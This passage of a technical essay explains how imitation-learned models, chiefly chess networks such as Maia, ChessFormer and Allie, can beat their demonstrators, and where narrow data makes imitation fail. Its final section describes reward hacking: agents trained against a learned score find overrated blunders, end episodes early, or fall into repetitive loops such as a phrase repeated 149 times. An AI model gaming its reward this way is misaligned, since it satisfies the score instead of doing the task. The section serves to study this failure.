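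Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. Sampling from the model also finds the best move 40% of the time, but choosing the model's most likely move finds it every time. The best move only has to be the most common one, so this would still work if players chose it 16% of the time and each of the other six 14% of the time.

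Voting makes play worse when many people make the same mistake. Suppose 45% of players choose the same tempting but wrong move, 35% find the best move and the remaining 20% are split evenly among five others. The most common move is then always wrong. The table gives the chance of playing the best move in the two cases.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 40% | 35% |
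| 0.5 | 73% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 27% |
| Close to 0 (top move) | 100% | 0% |

Taking the top move gains 60 percentage points in the first case and loses 35 in the second. If every position matters equally, the vote helps over a whole game when the first case, where mistakes are scattered, makes up more than about 37% of positions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the model's most likely action does. They also describe two situations in which the model is guaranteed to do better. In the first, a single expert occasionally acts at random, which is the same assumption that ILEED makes about its demonstrators. In the second, each expert is perfect on a different part of the task and acts at random elsewhere. The random choices are spread over all the actions, so the one expert who knows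 the correct action makes it the most likely.

### Chess models trained only on weak players

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. They named the models ChessFormer, but these are unrelated to the 2026 architecture of the same name behind Maia-3. The models were given neither ratings nor board positions as input. They learned only to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time.

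Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but neither exceeded its cap at a temperature of 1. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues rated their models indirectly. They rated the three Stockfish levels by having them play Maia bots on Lichess, then rated their own models from the games against Stockfish, so no person played the models. The weakest group's gain of about 500 points is still too large to be explained by errors in this procedure.

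They also examined where the gain came from, using 100 games that the 1000-capped model played at the low temperature. At each move they sampled 100 alternative moves at a temperature of 1 and compared Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances. The low temperature raised the average winning chance by 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The improvement was small in most positions but over five points in some. This would be expected if weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders, with different players blundering in different positions.

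The vote in this experiment is less direct than in the theory. The network usually has to pool moves from similar positions instead of counting the moves played in a single position. Because the models write one character at a time, at a low temperature they pick the most likely next character, not the most likely move. If three knight moves have probabilities of 15% each and a pawn move has 40%, the model will start by writing the letter for a knight, since the knight moves total 45%.

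### Why the third model didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500-capped model's result to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000-rated player. To check this, they measured the entropy of the moves played in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Entropy is higher when players' choices are more evenly spread. It was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

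This evidence is only a correlation across three datasets, which also differ in player strength. It leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat and many games are decided. High entropy also doesn't show that people's errors are independent, since players could be split between two popular mistakes.

Another explanation is that a small model that isn't given the board position has trouble playing much above 1500, whatever its training data. The first two models stopped at about the same level despite their different caps, which fits this explanation. A direct test would vary the diversity of play while keeping the players equally strong.

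The paper's toy experiment comes closer to this separation but doesn't achieve it. Five simulated experts sort random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. The model beats the best of them when the distortions are large and the temperature is low. But larger distortions also make each expert worse, and therefore easier to beat. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. That test had no human demonstrators, so it supports using low temperatures more than it supports the claim about surpassing people.

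### The same effect in Maia and Allie

The first Maia networks had already shown a similar effect. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* explains that each network plays above the ratings it was trained on because it makes the average move, presumably meaning the most common one. According to their Lichess profiles, the network trained on 1100-rated players (*maia1*) had a blitz rating of 1459, and the one trained on 1500-rated players (*maia5*) had a rating of 1686 in bullet, an even faster format. These ratings are snapshots and depend on who chose to play the bots, so the exact gaps mean little.

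Tests in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* also suggest that Maia can play better than the people it imitates. Against 2500-rated opponents, the strongest Maia network, which learned from players rated around 1900, performed at 2138. Allie, by contrast, fell well short of its 2500 setting even when it always played its top move, and it lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

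The theory assumes the model has learned the players' probabilities exactly. A network without search doesn't match strong players this closely. Voting can remove the players' scattered errors, but it doesn't supply the look-ahead the network lacks. This may be why voting helps most when the demonstrators are weak.

In a model with a rating input, temperature is a separate control. In the released program, Maia3, a temperature of 0 means always playing the top move, so a user who sets the rating to 1500 and the temperature to 0 should not expect the strength of a typical 1500-rated player.

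### Other ways to combine what people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that even plain sampling can beat the best demonstrator if people act mostly where they are competent. They call this *skill selection*, and they call the removal of scattered errors *skill denoising*.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that samples from their writing also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer every question.

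For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that plain sampling can beat both of them only if

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that this expert wrote the training example, and the average is over the test questions. The better expert on a question must therefore tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 for every question, and it falls to zero if both experts write equally often about everything.

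They tested these ideas by training language models on invented facts about fictional people and places, supplied by simulated experts. To test denoising, they gave every expert a random set of false beliefs. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

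To test selection, Abreu and colleagues gave the experts different specialities. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects. They present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but the experiment is not a hard test of this, because the false beliefs in the procedure they describe are again random substitutions.

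A rating input lets the user draw on the stronger players, but the selection is crude because it is based on overall strength. It doesn't distinguish a 1400-rated player who has studied one endgame thoroughly from other 1400-rated players, although such specialists may reach that endgame more often than others.

In the last kind, *skill generalization*, no single expert knows the answer. For example, a question might ask for the capital of a person's home country when one expert knows the country and another knows its capital. After training on the single facts and 80,000 combined ones that some expert knew, a language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the result to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Writing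 out the step turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each part.

None of these results involves discovering something entirely absent from the data. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning, and Abreu and colleagues exclude what they call "skill discovery" from their framework.

### Asking for a rating above the data

A more direct way to try to surpass the demonstrators is to request a rating higher than any of theirs. Maia-3 represents a rating as a mix of a weak vector for 0 and a strong vector for 5000. A request for 4000 raises the strong vector's share to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.6 for human ratings. The network produces move probabilities for this input, but training never compared them with anyone's moves, so they don't necessarily describe better play.

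For example, suppose players rated 1000 find the best move in some position 20% of the time, players rated 2000 find it 40% of the time, and players rated 3000 find it 50% of the time. A network that matches these figures might give that move a probability of 55% at 4000, stay at 50% or drop to 30%. All three fit the training data equally well, because the straight line determines the input at 4000 but not how the network responds to it.

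*Chessformer* describes the vector at 5000 as "engine-level", but Maia-3 learned from human games, so the description reflects where the developers placed the anchor, which adds no knowledge of stronger play. Allie's strong vector stands for a rating of 3000, but Allie's formula would also accept 3500, by adding 1.2 times the strong vector and subtracting 0.2 times the weak one.

There seems to be no published measurement of Maia-3's playing strength at settings above the human range. *Chessformer* reports how well the model predicts human moves, which can't test a setting of 4000 because no human plays at that level. The evidence is limited even below 3000, since the main test set has only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, which gives a margin of error of more than seven percentage points. Litman varied the rating input only from 700 to 2500. The project's website, Maia Chess, gives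 a range of 600 to 2600, and the model card, CSSLab's *Maia3 79M*, says the model is not intended for maximum playing strength.

The available evidence gives little reason to expect the model to outperform the people it imitates. Without search, Allie could not reach even a 2500 rating, although its data includes that level. UniMaia's play got stronger when the requested rating was far below those in its data. Its frozen engine probably caused this, and Maia-3 has no such engine, but a request outside the data can evidently have the opposite of the intended effect.

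Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer as another possible way to surpass the demonstrators, since a user can ask it for a higher return than any in the data. They call this promising but didn't test it. Such requests had little success in Weaver and colleagues' racing experiments. T-REX has a better record of surpassing its demonstrations, but it extrapolates a reward and then has an agent learn by practice to earn it. A chess model that is only given a higher rating gets no such practice.

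A more reliable way to get stronger play is to add games by stronger players. *Chessformer* trained a separate network of the same general design on games that Leela had played against itself with the help of search. The new network surpassed the one that had produced those games, and versions of Leela that used networks of this design beat Stockfish in several tournaments, so the design can support play far above the human level. One could also add engine games to Maia-3's training data and label them with engine ratings. But engines differ from people in style as well as strength, so the model might learn to play like an engine at high settings without learning what separates a good human player from a better one.

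### What a judge can correct

A score based on log-probability already reflects the players' vote. Changing the temperature multiplies the gaps between the moves' log-probabilities by the same factor, so it never changes their order within a position. In the example with scattered mistakes, the best move gets the highest score even though each player finds it only 40% of the time. A model trained on mediocre players can therefore be better at scoring moves than those players are at choosing them.

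How much better the model can do depends on how many errors the players share, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that many errors remain uncorrected. At the lowest temperature, the 1000-capped model's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Some of the other moves were surely almost as good, but a judge that ranked moves by this model's probabilities would usually rank a different move first than Stockfish does.

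A log-probability score also repeats any mistake that most demonstrators make. The skill-ratio score can sometimes avoid this. Suppose the players who fell for the tempting move 45% of the time were the strong ones, and weak players fall for it even more often:

| Move | Strong players | Weak players | Log-probability at high skill | Skill-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 35% | 20% | −1.05 | 0.56 |
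| Tempting mistake | 45% | 60% | −0.80 | −0.29 |

The log-probability ranks the mistake first, while the skill ratio ranks the best move first because strong players choose it more often than weak players do. But if each move is equally common among strong and weak players, both moves score 0. And if strong players fall into a trap more often than weak ones, perhaps because only they know the idea behind it, the losing move gets a positive score. The comparison can therefore correct only mistakes that become rarer with skill.

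We can also use the same comparison to get more skilled play without giving the network a rating outside its data. We multiply each strong-player probability by its ratio to the weak-player probability, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the combined score from contrastive decoding with β set to 1. If the remaining 20% of choices are the same for both groups, the best move rises from 35% to 53% and the mistake falls from 45% to 29%. The result would beat the strong players in this position, but only because they happen to choose the best move more often than weak players do. The method would also exaggerate any harmless habit that strong players have.

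Using a rating of 4000 as the high level in the skill ratio is riskier, because the ratio then compares a probability that was tested in training with one that wasn't. If a model plays badly at that setting, it loses games and the user can see the problem. But the user can't tell an inaccurate score for a move from an accurate one without an independent measure of quality.

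## When does narrow training data make imitation fail?

Imitation works only where the training data has enough *coverage*, meaning the recordings contain the situations, actions and skill levels the user will later ask about. A very large dataset can still have poor coverage. For example, a million laps by drivers who never leave the racing line contain no information about getting back onto it. Recordings can cover too few situations, skill levels, people or conditions, or leave out something the demonstrators knew. These gaps cause different errors, and more recordings of the same kind rarely fill them.

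### Few situations

An imitator that chooses wrongly on 1% of steps has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of making at least one mistake in a run of 100 steps. One mistake may do little harm, but it can lead to a state that no expert visited, where the imitator has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*. BeTAIL's sequence model had this problem when its car drifted slightly wide.

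How many steps the imitator loses depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. If it always recovers at the next step, it loses about one step in 100. If it never recovers, it loses every step from the first mistake onwards, which is 37 steps on average in a 100-step run. Doubling the run to 200 steps roughly triples the average loss, to 114 steps.

Ross and Bagnell turned this argument into a general bound in 2010. Suppose the imitator errs on a fraction ε of steps in the states that the expert visits, and each of the H steps in a run is worth at most 1. The imitator then falls short of the expert by at most about εH², because its first mistake has a probability of about ε at each of the H steps and can reduce its total by at most H. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that the loss can grow this fast even in an environment with only three states.

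But cloning doesn't always do this badly. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same cross-entropy that the chess models use. With n recorded runs, they prove that the shortfall is at most on the order of

R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could represent. The length of the run does not appear in this formula. If every step is worth up to 1, then R equals H, and the shortfall grows in proportion to H instead of H².

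If a candidate policy would disagree with the expert at least once in 10% of runs, the chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 50 recorded runs is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, however long the runs are. Training therefore tends to eliminate policies that make a mistake at any point in a run, which prevents errors from compounding after a first mistake.

This result has three conditions:

- The expert must always take the same action in the same state.
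- The model must use the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the shortfall can again grow with H².
- The expert's policy must be one that the model can represent.

Human demonstrators usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Chess players vary their moves, and a network without search may be unable to represent the play of a master who calculates several moves ahead. For experts who vary their actions, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall must sometimes grow with H², although it can grow more slowly if mistakes are easy to recover from. Their experiments used trained agents as the experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. When they scaled the total reward to be the same for every run length, the shortfall did not increase with length. This is only weak evidence about human data, because a network can imitate another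 network much more easily than it can imitate a person.

The classic remedy is DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reaches. The training data then includes the states that follow the learner's mistakes. DAgger's guarantee is on the order of μH · log|Π| / n, where μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. μ is small on a wide, empty road, but beside a cliff it may be the value of the whole run. Foster and colleagues prove that such methods can't improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions, though they expect the methods to help in practice.

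Having an expert comment on every step is expensive. Recording deliberate mistakes and recoveries, as robot operators did for ALIGN, is cheaper, but those recordings helped little until the researchers labelled the good and bad parts.

Data from players of mixed ability covers more situations than expert data, because weak players often reach bad positions. But the model also needs data with the right combinations of skill and position. If strong players almost never reach a certain kind of lost position, a model conditioned on a 2500 rating has to extrapolate what they would do there from how beginners play it and how masters play elsewhere. A model used to judge other people's moves has the same gap in its training data, although its errors do not lead it into worse positions.

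### Few skill levels

If every recording comes from an expert, the skill label never changes, so the network cannot learn how the label should affect its predictions. A user can still enter a low rating, but the skill-ratio score would then compare a learned probability with an essentially arbitrary one. Adding recordings from a few beginners is not enough if they and the experts are never in similar situations, because the model has to extrapolate how one group would behave in situations that only the other encountered.

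Imitation fails less severely at the ends of the rating scale. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained the original Maia networks on players rated up to about 1900. The networks predicted the moves of stronger players less accurately, and the best versions of Leela and Stockfish became competitive with Maia at predicting them.

Maia-3 has far more data from strong players but still has difficulty predicting moves at the highest ratings. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested a small version of it on Lichess games. It predicted 62.9% of moves by players rated 2700 to 2800 and 59.8% by those rated 2900 to 3000. There are few human games at this level. Declared bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 12–42% of the data Carlson first extracted between 2800 and 2900, 59–77% between 2900 and 3000, and 76–98% above 3000. A model trained on such data without filtering would learn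 to play like an engine when given a rating of 3000.

Carlson removed those accounts and then tried to improve the predictions. His system, Matilda, takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and adjusts their probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations. In blitz games by people rated over 3000, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson compared versions trained on the same data with and without the evaluations and found that the evaluations produced the gain, so more elite games alone would probably not have achieved it. Imitation of top players may therefore be limited partly by a lack of look-ahead, not just by a shortage of data. The result comes from a single author, and the top group had only 105 players.

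Models conditioned on returns have a stricter requirement. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, name three conditions under which such a model will deliver roughly the return it is asked for:

1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the demonstrators achieved the requested return with a probability of at least α.
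2. *Near-determinism.* An action leads to something other than its usual result with a probability of at most ε.
3. *A consistent target.* After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received.

With unlimited data and a reward of at most 1 per step, the shortfall from the requested return is at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε is the chance that an action has an unusual result, α is the fraction of demonstrations that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. Chance results can therefore cause a larger shortfall when the requested return is rarer in the demonstrations. In a ten-step task where one action in 1,000 has an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if one demonstration in ten achieved the target. If only one in 100 did, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

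Limited data makes rare targets harder still to reach, even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two routes, with possible rewards of 1 per step on one and 0.5 on the other. Their demonstrators seldom collect the higher reward several times in a row. The probability of a total reward of k is proportional to 0.1^k on the better route and 0.25^k on the worse one, so a model asked for a return of 3 will favour the worse route by about 16 to 1. The model would choose the better route only if asked for a return above half the number of steps, which the worse route can't reach. In a 20-step task, fewer than one recorded run in ten billion would reach such a return.

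### Two good halves that the model can't join

The last example is hard because the model learns from the returns of whole runs. The same limitation can stop it from combining the good parts of different runs, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose the data contains two runs that start in the same place and pass through the same midpoint:

| Run | First half | Second half | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
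| 1 | Left, earns 5 | Up, earns 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Right, earns 0 | Down, earns 5 | 5 |

Going left and then down would earn 10, and both steps are in the data. But at the start, left and right both have the label 5, so a model asked for 5 chooses between them at random and earns exactly 5 either way. If it goes left, it earns 5 and its target falls to 0, so it then goes up and earns nothing more. If it goes right, its target stays at 5, so it then goes down and earns 5.

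If the user asks for a total of 10, no recorded run from the start matches, so nothing in the data favors going left. A model that also takes its earlier moves as input has a further problem, because left was always followed by up in the data. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can solve the puzzle. They calculate that the midpoint is worth 5 if the agent then goes down, so left is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and right only 5.

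*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that return-conditioned models can fail to stitch even when nothing is random and the data contains every action in every state. It constructs cases where models that see only the current state have a large loss, and proves that a Decision Transformer can fail regardless of history length.

To fix this, they generate the missing runs. They train one network to predict what each action leads to and another to imitate the demonstrators, then use the two together to simulate new runs. In the example, the simulated demonstrator goes left half the time and down half the time, so a quarter of the simulated runs earn 10. A return-conditioned model trained on those runs can then learn the best route. This method did better than existing ones on several simulated robot tasks. It needs far more simulated runs when success depends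 on many good choices in a row. If each choice is right half the time, ten in a row will all be right in only one run out of 1,024. The simulated runs are also only as accurate as the network that predicts the results of actions.

A single rating can hide a player's separate strengths. A chess player with excellent openings and poor endgames may have the same rating as one with the opposite strengths. If no player in the training data is good at both, no rating setting represents a player who is.

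### Few people

If the data contains one strong player and one weak player, the model can't separate skill from personal habit. Suppose half of all players have some habit unrelated to strength. With one person at each level, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two has it, and the model would then associate it with strength or weakness. Recording another thousand games by the same two players would not help, but with 100 people at each level, the shares who have the habit would typically differ by only about seven percentage points.

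Pan and colleagues varied the number of demonstrators from two to eight in their work on estimating expertise. Each demonstrator supplied 5,000 recorded steps of a simulated four-legged robot. When the shares of good behaviour ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were almost perfect even with two demonstrators. When all the shares lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the results were as follows:

| Demonstrators | Average error in the estimated share | Reward of the agent trained on the score |
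|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.140 | 6,051 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 5,637 |
| 6 | 0.097 | 5,932 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 6,147 |

With two demonstrators, the method estimated their shares as 0.19 and 0.29; the true values were 0.05 and 0.15. It still ranked them correctly, and the final agent did about as well as with eight demonstrators because practice in the simulator corrected most of the errors. This result is encouraging only about using few demonstrators. The experiment couldn't show whether the method confuses style with skill, because every demonstrator was a mixture of the same two policies and had no personal style.

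Chess players' mistakes are highly individual, so a model trained on a single weak player will learn that person's mistakes rather than those of weak players in general. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) retrained Maia separately on the games of each of 400 players. To identify an unknown member of the group from 100 games, they chose the player whose model best predicted the moves. They were right 98% of the time, and 99% when they used only the blunders. The personal models also predicted other people's moves less well than the ordinary Maia did.

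Fitting a model to one person also takes a great deal of data:

| Games by the player | Closest ordinary Maia | Maia retrained on the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Retraining on 1,000 games made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the network memorised details of those games that did not carry over to new ones.

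A later system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games from a new player. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, started with Maia-2, which has one vector for each of its 11 rating categories. They chose equal numbers of "prototype" players with long histories from every category, gave each player a separate vector, and trained the whole network on these players' games. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and mixes their vectors into a starting vector. Further training adjusts only that vector.

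With 20 games from a new player, Maia4All raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the older method achieved with 5,000. Retraining Maia-2's rating vector directly, without the prototypes, reached only 51.9%. Twenty games are enough only because the prototype players supplied up to 2,500 each. Accuracy fell when Tang and colleagues used only weak, only average or only strong players as prototypes. A few recordings of one person can therefore be useful, as long as the rest of the data covers many people at many skill levels.

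A model that grades skill could also use a vector for each person to help keep style out of the rating. Matilda has one for each player. Carlson trained the part of the model that contains these vectors after freezing the rest, so the rating should account for strength and the vector for personal preferences. But this can't separate strength from preferences if each level has only one player. Recordings of the same people before and after they improved would be better evidence, because much of their style stays the same.

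### Few conditions

People also behave differently under different conditions, and the clock is one of the most important in online chess. Maia-3's training data included only blitz games and left out every position after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) uses the same network design but adds the time limit, both players' remaining time and the speed of recent moves as inputs. Its training data included very fast games (bullet) and slower ones (rapid) as well as blitz, and kept the moves made with little time left.

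They compared a version of the same size with Maia-3 on games from May 2026:

| Test positions | Maia-3 | Clock-aware model | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz without time scrambles, as Maia-3's developers test it | 57.46% | 57.88% | 0.42 |
| All blitz | 57.04% | 57.60% | 0.56 |
| Bullet, blitz and rapid | 55.45% | 56.79% | 1.34 |

The lead was 4.92 points in critical time trouble, when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. So most of the lead appears under conditions that were absent from Maia-3's training data.

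The two models differ in their data as well as their inputs. To measure the clock's contribution, Dziwniel and Lu replaced their model's clock readings with those from another position, chosen at random from games with the same time limit. This removed 4.3 points of the 4.9-point lead, which suggests that nearly all of it came from the clock. But the test probably overstates the clock's benefit, because false readings can mislead a model that has learned to rely on them.

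A fairer test compares two smaller models trained on the same data, one of which received no clock information. The clock-aware model led by 0.73 points overall and 2.45 in critical time trouble, about half the lead over Maia-3 in each case. The rest of that lead presumably comes from the broader data and other differences in training. This split is approximate, because the smaller models may benefit less from the clock than the larger one.

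Without clock information, the model also learns a blend of unhurried and rushed play at a given rating. On average, human moves were 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than Stockfish's best with plenty of time and 136 worse in critical time trouble. The model without the clock played slightly too weakly with plenty of time and 15 centipawns too well in time trouble. The clock-aware model came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average in time trouble.

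In another test, Dziwniel and Lu used about 183,000 positions in which people were short of time. In the positions with critical time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the clock-aware model on 11.4%. When the researchers told the model that the player had plenty of time in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. A clock input is therefore useful for grading moves, because the user can set the clock to a comfortable level and grade each move against unhurried play. Without that input, the blunders strong players make in a hurry raise the probability that the model assigns to those blunders at high skill.

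Maia-3's developers discarded time scrambles, which also keeps the blunders made in them out of the training data. This is reasonable for a model meant to judge ordinary play, but it leaves the model without examples of hurried play. Adding other kinds of games creates a different problem because Lichess rates each kind separately. Tang and colleagues point out that an 1800 player in rapid is much weaker than an 1800 player in blitz, so a model trained on both also needs the game type as an input.

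### Information the imitator doesn't have

The clock is one example of an input that demonstrators can see and an imitator may not. A missing input can make the imitator's predictions less accurate, and it can also make the imitator fail at a task that every demonstrator completes. Suppose an exit is behind the left door in half of the demonstrations and the right door in the other half, and every demonstrator knows which door to take. An imitator without this knowledge learns to choose each door half the time, so it will be wrong in half of its attempts.

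A sequence model's own choices become part of its input. Suppose that everyone in the training data who went left had the exit on the left. After choosing left at random, the model will continue as if the exit were there, although the chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues (2021) analysed this as a mistake about cause and effect. The model treats its own action as evidence of where the exit is, which is valid only for the actions of a demonstrator who knew.

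A model can make the same mistake about its own skill. Suppose half the moves in the data come from strong players, who blunder 2% of the time, and half from weak players, who blunder 20% of the time, with no ratings. At first the model blunders 11% of the time. Weak players are ten times as likely to blunder, so after one blunder the model assigns a 91% probability to the player being weak, and its chance of another blunder rises to 18%. This is the right prediction for a human game. But when the model is playing and the blunder was just an unlucky draw from its own probabilities, it will go on to play worse even though its ability hasn't changed. These errors can compound even in familiar positions.

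An explicit skill input should reduce the problem, because the model no longer has to infer the player's strength from the moves. If the rating separated strong from weak players perfectly, the chance of another blunder in the example would stay at 2%. But ratings are imprecise, and people have bad days. If 5% of highly rated players are playing like weak ones, the chance of a blunder is 2.9% at first and 8.2% after one blunder. That is lower than it was without the rating, but still almost three times the initial chance.

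Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a rating input stops a chess model from imitating a weaker player after it makes mistakes. Indirect evidence suggests that the problem could occur. Earlier positions improved Maia-3's predictions, apparently by providing information about the player that the rating doesn't, and the model can also use that information when it plays its own moves. Maia-2 is less exposed because the only position it receives is the current one, but a bad position is still some evidence that a weak player reached it.

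A model that judges human games doesn't have this problem, since a human's earlier moves are evidence about that human. For an acting policy, the remedies are to leave out the history, give the model the information the demonstrators had, or have experts correct it in the states it reaches. A skill input supplies only information about skill, so in the example with the doors, setting the rating to the maximum would still not give the model the exit's location.

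### Narrow imitation of chatbots

Language models also copy some things more easily than others. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on the answers of stronger chatbots and found that the smaller models copied style more than ability. Narrow data would be expected to have this effect. Every example shows the stronger model's tone and layout, so a few thousand examples are enough to learn them. But each fact or method may appear only once or not at all, so the smaller model has to rely on its existing knowledge for the rest.

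Imitating style takes very little data. Tang and colleagues tested their two-stage method on authors, using the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and the 100 Project Gutenberg authors with the most text as prototypes. With about 2,000 tokens from a new author, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 16.5, compared with 16.8 without the prototypes. The gain is small, and the test measures only how well the model predicts an author's text, not whether it learned what the author knew.

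Results since 2023 suggest that imitation can transfer ability when the examples cover the task densely. In the RARO experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on expert answers greatly improved accuracy on the Countdown number puzzle. Countdown problems are all alike, so the examples cover the task well, though part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. On the more varied problems of DeepMath, the same training helped a small model much less and slightly lowered a larger one's accuracy. The experiments used only one family of models, and fine-tuning on much more varied expert answers might do better.

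Style is therefore the main danger for a judge of text. If all the "expert" examples come from one chatbot, a score that compares expert with ordinary text may mostly measure resemblance to that chatbot's style. Using expert examples from several sources would make this less likely, just as using several chess players at each level would make a model less likely to learn one player's style instead of skill.

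### Checks before trusting a model

A single accuracy figure can hide all of these gaps, so it's worth running more specific tests:

- Count how many different people supplied the data at each skill level, and how often each level appears in each kind of situation and condition. Look for bots and other accounts whose label means something different from everyone else's.
- Test on people who are entirely absent from the training data, and on games played after it was collected. If the model does much worse on new people than on new games by familiar ones, it has learned individual habits.
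- Compare the predicted probabilities with what people actually did, separately for each level and condition. Top-move accuracy is not enough, because, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out, it misses the natural variability of human decisions. Blunder rates are a good supplement.
- Shuffle the skill labels among the test positions. If the predictions hardly get worse, the network is making little use of the label and the skill-ratio score will contain little information.
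- Remove one demonstrator at a time, retrain the model and compare the scores. If the ranking of two actions depends on one person, it may reflect that person's style.
- Let an acting model complete whole runs, and check whether its error rate rises with the number of steps. A model tested only on recorded states has never had to deal with its own mistakes.
- Give a model that reads the history the same position twice, once after a sound sequence of moves and once after a sequence that contains a blunder, with the rating unchanged. If its play is clearly weaker the second time, compare the drop with that of people who have the same rating and have just blundered. Some decline is human, but a policy meant to play well shouldn't copy it.
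- Have an independent measure, such as a chess engine or a physical test of the robot, grade a sample of the actions that the model scores highest and lowest. Include actions that were rare in the data, since those scores are the least reliable.

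## What happens when an agent is trained hard against the score?

An agent that trains long enough against a learned score tends to find actions the model overrates. The training data contains few or no examples of most of these actions, so tests on human behaviour seldom reveal the problem.

Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and people almost always choose one of three. The model's skill-ratio scores are off by about 0.1 for those three and by about 1 for the other 27, which are all blunders with a true score of −1. A test on human games would find a typical error of about 0.1, so the model would look very accurate. But the errors on the blunders go in both directions, and the largest positive one averages about 2. The most overrated blunder therefore scores about 1, more than the 0.69 of the good move A in the earlier example. Human games rarely include that move, so they provide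 almost no data to correct its score. An agent that tries every move will find it and keep playing it.

### Predictable play and strange play

If the reward is the log-probability of each action at high skill, the agent learns to be more predictable than any person. Suppose skilled players face 100 positions with two equally good moves each, and choose one move 60% of the time and the other 40%. A typical player's log-probabilities add up to −67.3. An agent that always picks the more common move gets −51.1, although the model would produce that sequence only about once in 10²² attempts. Because a log-probability can't exceed zero, each further step can only lower the total, so an agent that can end the episode early can score higher by doing so.

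In text, the most predictable behaviour is often repetition. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small language model (the student) writes an answer and a larger one (the teacher) scores each token. The score is the token's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. Subtracting the second term should discourage the student from settling on a few safe phrases, but the share of answers containing repetitive loops still rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. One phrase, "I hope it is correct", appeared 149 times in a row.

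The teacher reads what the student has already written, and text that has repeated many times will probably repeat again. In controlled tests, sixteen repetitions reduced the difference between the two models' predictions by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher the beginnings of the student's loops, it continued them 93% of the time. Any judge that reads the agent's earlier actions could have this weakness, because the agent can create a context that makes its next action likely.

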